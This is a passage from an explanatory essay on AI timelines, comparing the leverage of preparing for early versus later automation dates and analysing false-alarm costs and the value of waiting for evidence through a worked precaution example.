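Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much leverage people have if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Which scenario to focus on depends on the work. Experienced researchers and policymakers trying to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage in the 2027 scenario, if they can start immediately. Funders with the same aim probably have more in the 2035 scenario, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover should perhaps focus on the 2045 scenario.

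Longer timelines also give a movement time to grow. According to the note, the effective altruism community, from which much of this work comes, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. If that continued for eight more years, its resources would be two to six times as large. But governments and others would probably also be spending more on the problem by then, so each extra dollar might do less.

The note includes separate estimates by two of its authors of how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. Both thought it would be better with automation in 2035 than in 2027, one by about 30% and the other by about 50%. If the two dates were equally likely, someone would have to be able to reduce the risk of takeover by 30% to 50% more in the early case to justify focusing on it. The authors admit that they guessed many of the inputs and could easily have reached a different ranking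 on another day, so the percentages shouldn't count for much. The reasons for a funder and a researcher to plan for different dates don't depend on them.

The note partly supports Greenblatt on whether work carries over. Researchers who train for an early date can move to other problems if it passes. But some long-term work would suffer if it waited until then. A politician may need years in junior office before reaching a senior one, and an AI safety community in China would take a long time to build.

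Greenblatt's advice is therefore strongest for people who can do useful technical or policy work now, and weaker for donors, students and people founding institutions. He is somewhat sympathetic to the view that work on improving the long-term future has more leverage if timelines are long, although he doesn't currently hold it. Ord proposes that different people prepare for different dates, so that every plausible date is covered.

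Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, finds the reasons for acting on short timelines slightly stronger than those for acting on longer ones and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. On the outside forecaster's revised timeline, that is about six years away, half as far as the median. This could be a sensible average for a whole field, but if everyone used it as their own deadline, nobody would be ready if AI arrived next year. Delaney also thinks people should specialize, with staff at leading AI companies preparing for the earliest dates and high-school students for later ones.

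### The cost of a false alarm

If 1,000 firms each bought the $1 million precaution when the probability was 18.5%, they would spend $1 billion and avoid losses of about $1.85 billion. But about 815 of them would have prepared for a machine that didn't arrive, and their managers would have to explain the expense. A manager who expects to be judged on the outcome therefore has a reason to prepare too little.

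People who warn others can also lose credibility. Roulston and Smith modeled a public that responds less often the more false alarms it hears, and found that the best threshold for a warning was then higher than C/L. In their simplest version, it was about 58% even when protection cost almost nothing, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. That figure depends on how quickly people are assumed to stop listening, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood. With a more tolerant public and a C/L of 0.01, the best threshold was about 30%.

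The firm should still prepare at 18.5%, because it has no one else to persuade. An adviser who can only say "prepare" or stay silent has a harder choice. Suppose he expects to give one more warning later, when the chance of a machine will be 50% and preparing will save the firm $4 million on average. If a false alarm now would halve the chance that the firm listens then, warning it today costs 0.815 × 0.5 × $4 million, or about $1.6 million, in lost credibility, which is nearly twice the $850,000 the warning would save. He can avoid much of this cost by telling the firm that the chance is 19% and that there will probably be no machine.

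Even careful probabilities may not help if listeners remember only one year from the forecast. Ord expects some people to dismiss short timelines altogether once 2027 has passed, because so many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a prediction. He also worries about AI safety advocates who give up their principles to please whichever companies or politicians are powerful now. If AI takes another decade, other people may be in charge by then, and the advocates' reputations will still be damaged.

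It can still make sense to prepare after a predicted date is missed. After three years without a machine, the outside forecaster's original timeline gives a 13% chance that it will arrive in the next three. At the same prices, the precaution he rejected at 5% would now be worth buying even if the informed party had never said anything. Mowshowitz similarly argues that an AI plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if 2027 passes uneventfully.

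### When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

Waiting can't be worth more than perfect foresight. Palmer and Richardson imagine an oracle that is always right about the weather. A firm with such an oracle would pay for the precaution only when it was needed, so its average cost would be the probability of the event times C. CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, gives the same formula. At a probability of 18.5%, the average cost is $185,000, compared with $1 million for preparing now. The firm should therefore never pay more than the difference, $815,000, for any test, study or inspection.

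Real evidence is usually worth far less, because it has value only if it could change the decision. The half-size prototype is a good test of whose timeline is better, but the firm shouldn't wait for it. If the prototype failed, the chance of a machine within three years would fall only from 18.5% to about 11%, which is still above the threshold, so the firm would buy the precaution either way.

The test has some value if the forecaster starts with a weight of 0.2 on the informed party's timeline, which puts the chance of the machine arriving at 14%. A failed test would then lower that chance to 9%, and the firm could skip the precaution and save its money. Knowing the result today would be worth only about $74,000. If the firm has to wait a year, the value falls to about $28,000, because the machine might arrive in the meantime. An 11% rise in the price of the precaution would eliminate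 the remaining value.

For AI, Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses remain. Forecasts can still change a lot before then. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that he recorded a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but they were shortening again by the time he published it. In the spring, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, raised his probability from about 15% to just under 30%, which would have crossed the threshold for any precaution with a C/L of 0.2.

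When forecasts move this quickly, it makes sense to look for precautions that one can take in stages or reverse. The firm with a 14% forecast might pay a supplier to hold today's price until the prototype result is known. But the firm would do better to prepare now unless the fee is under $28,000.
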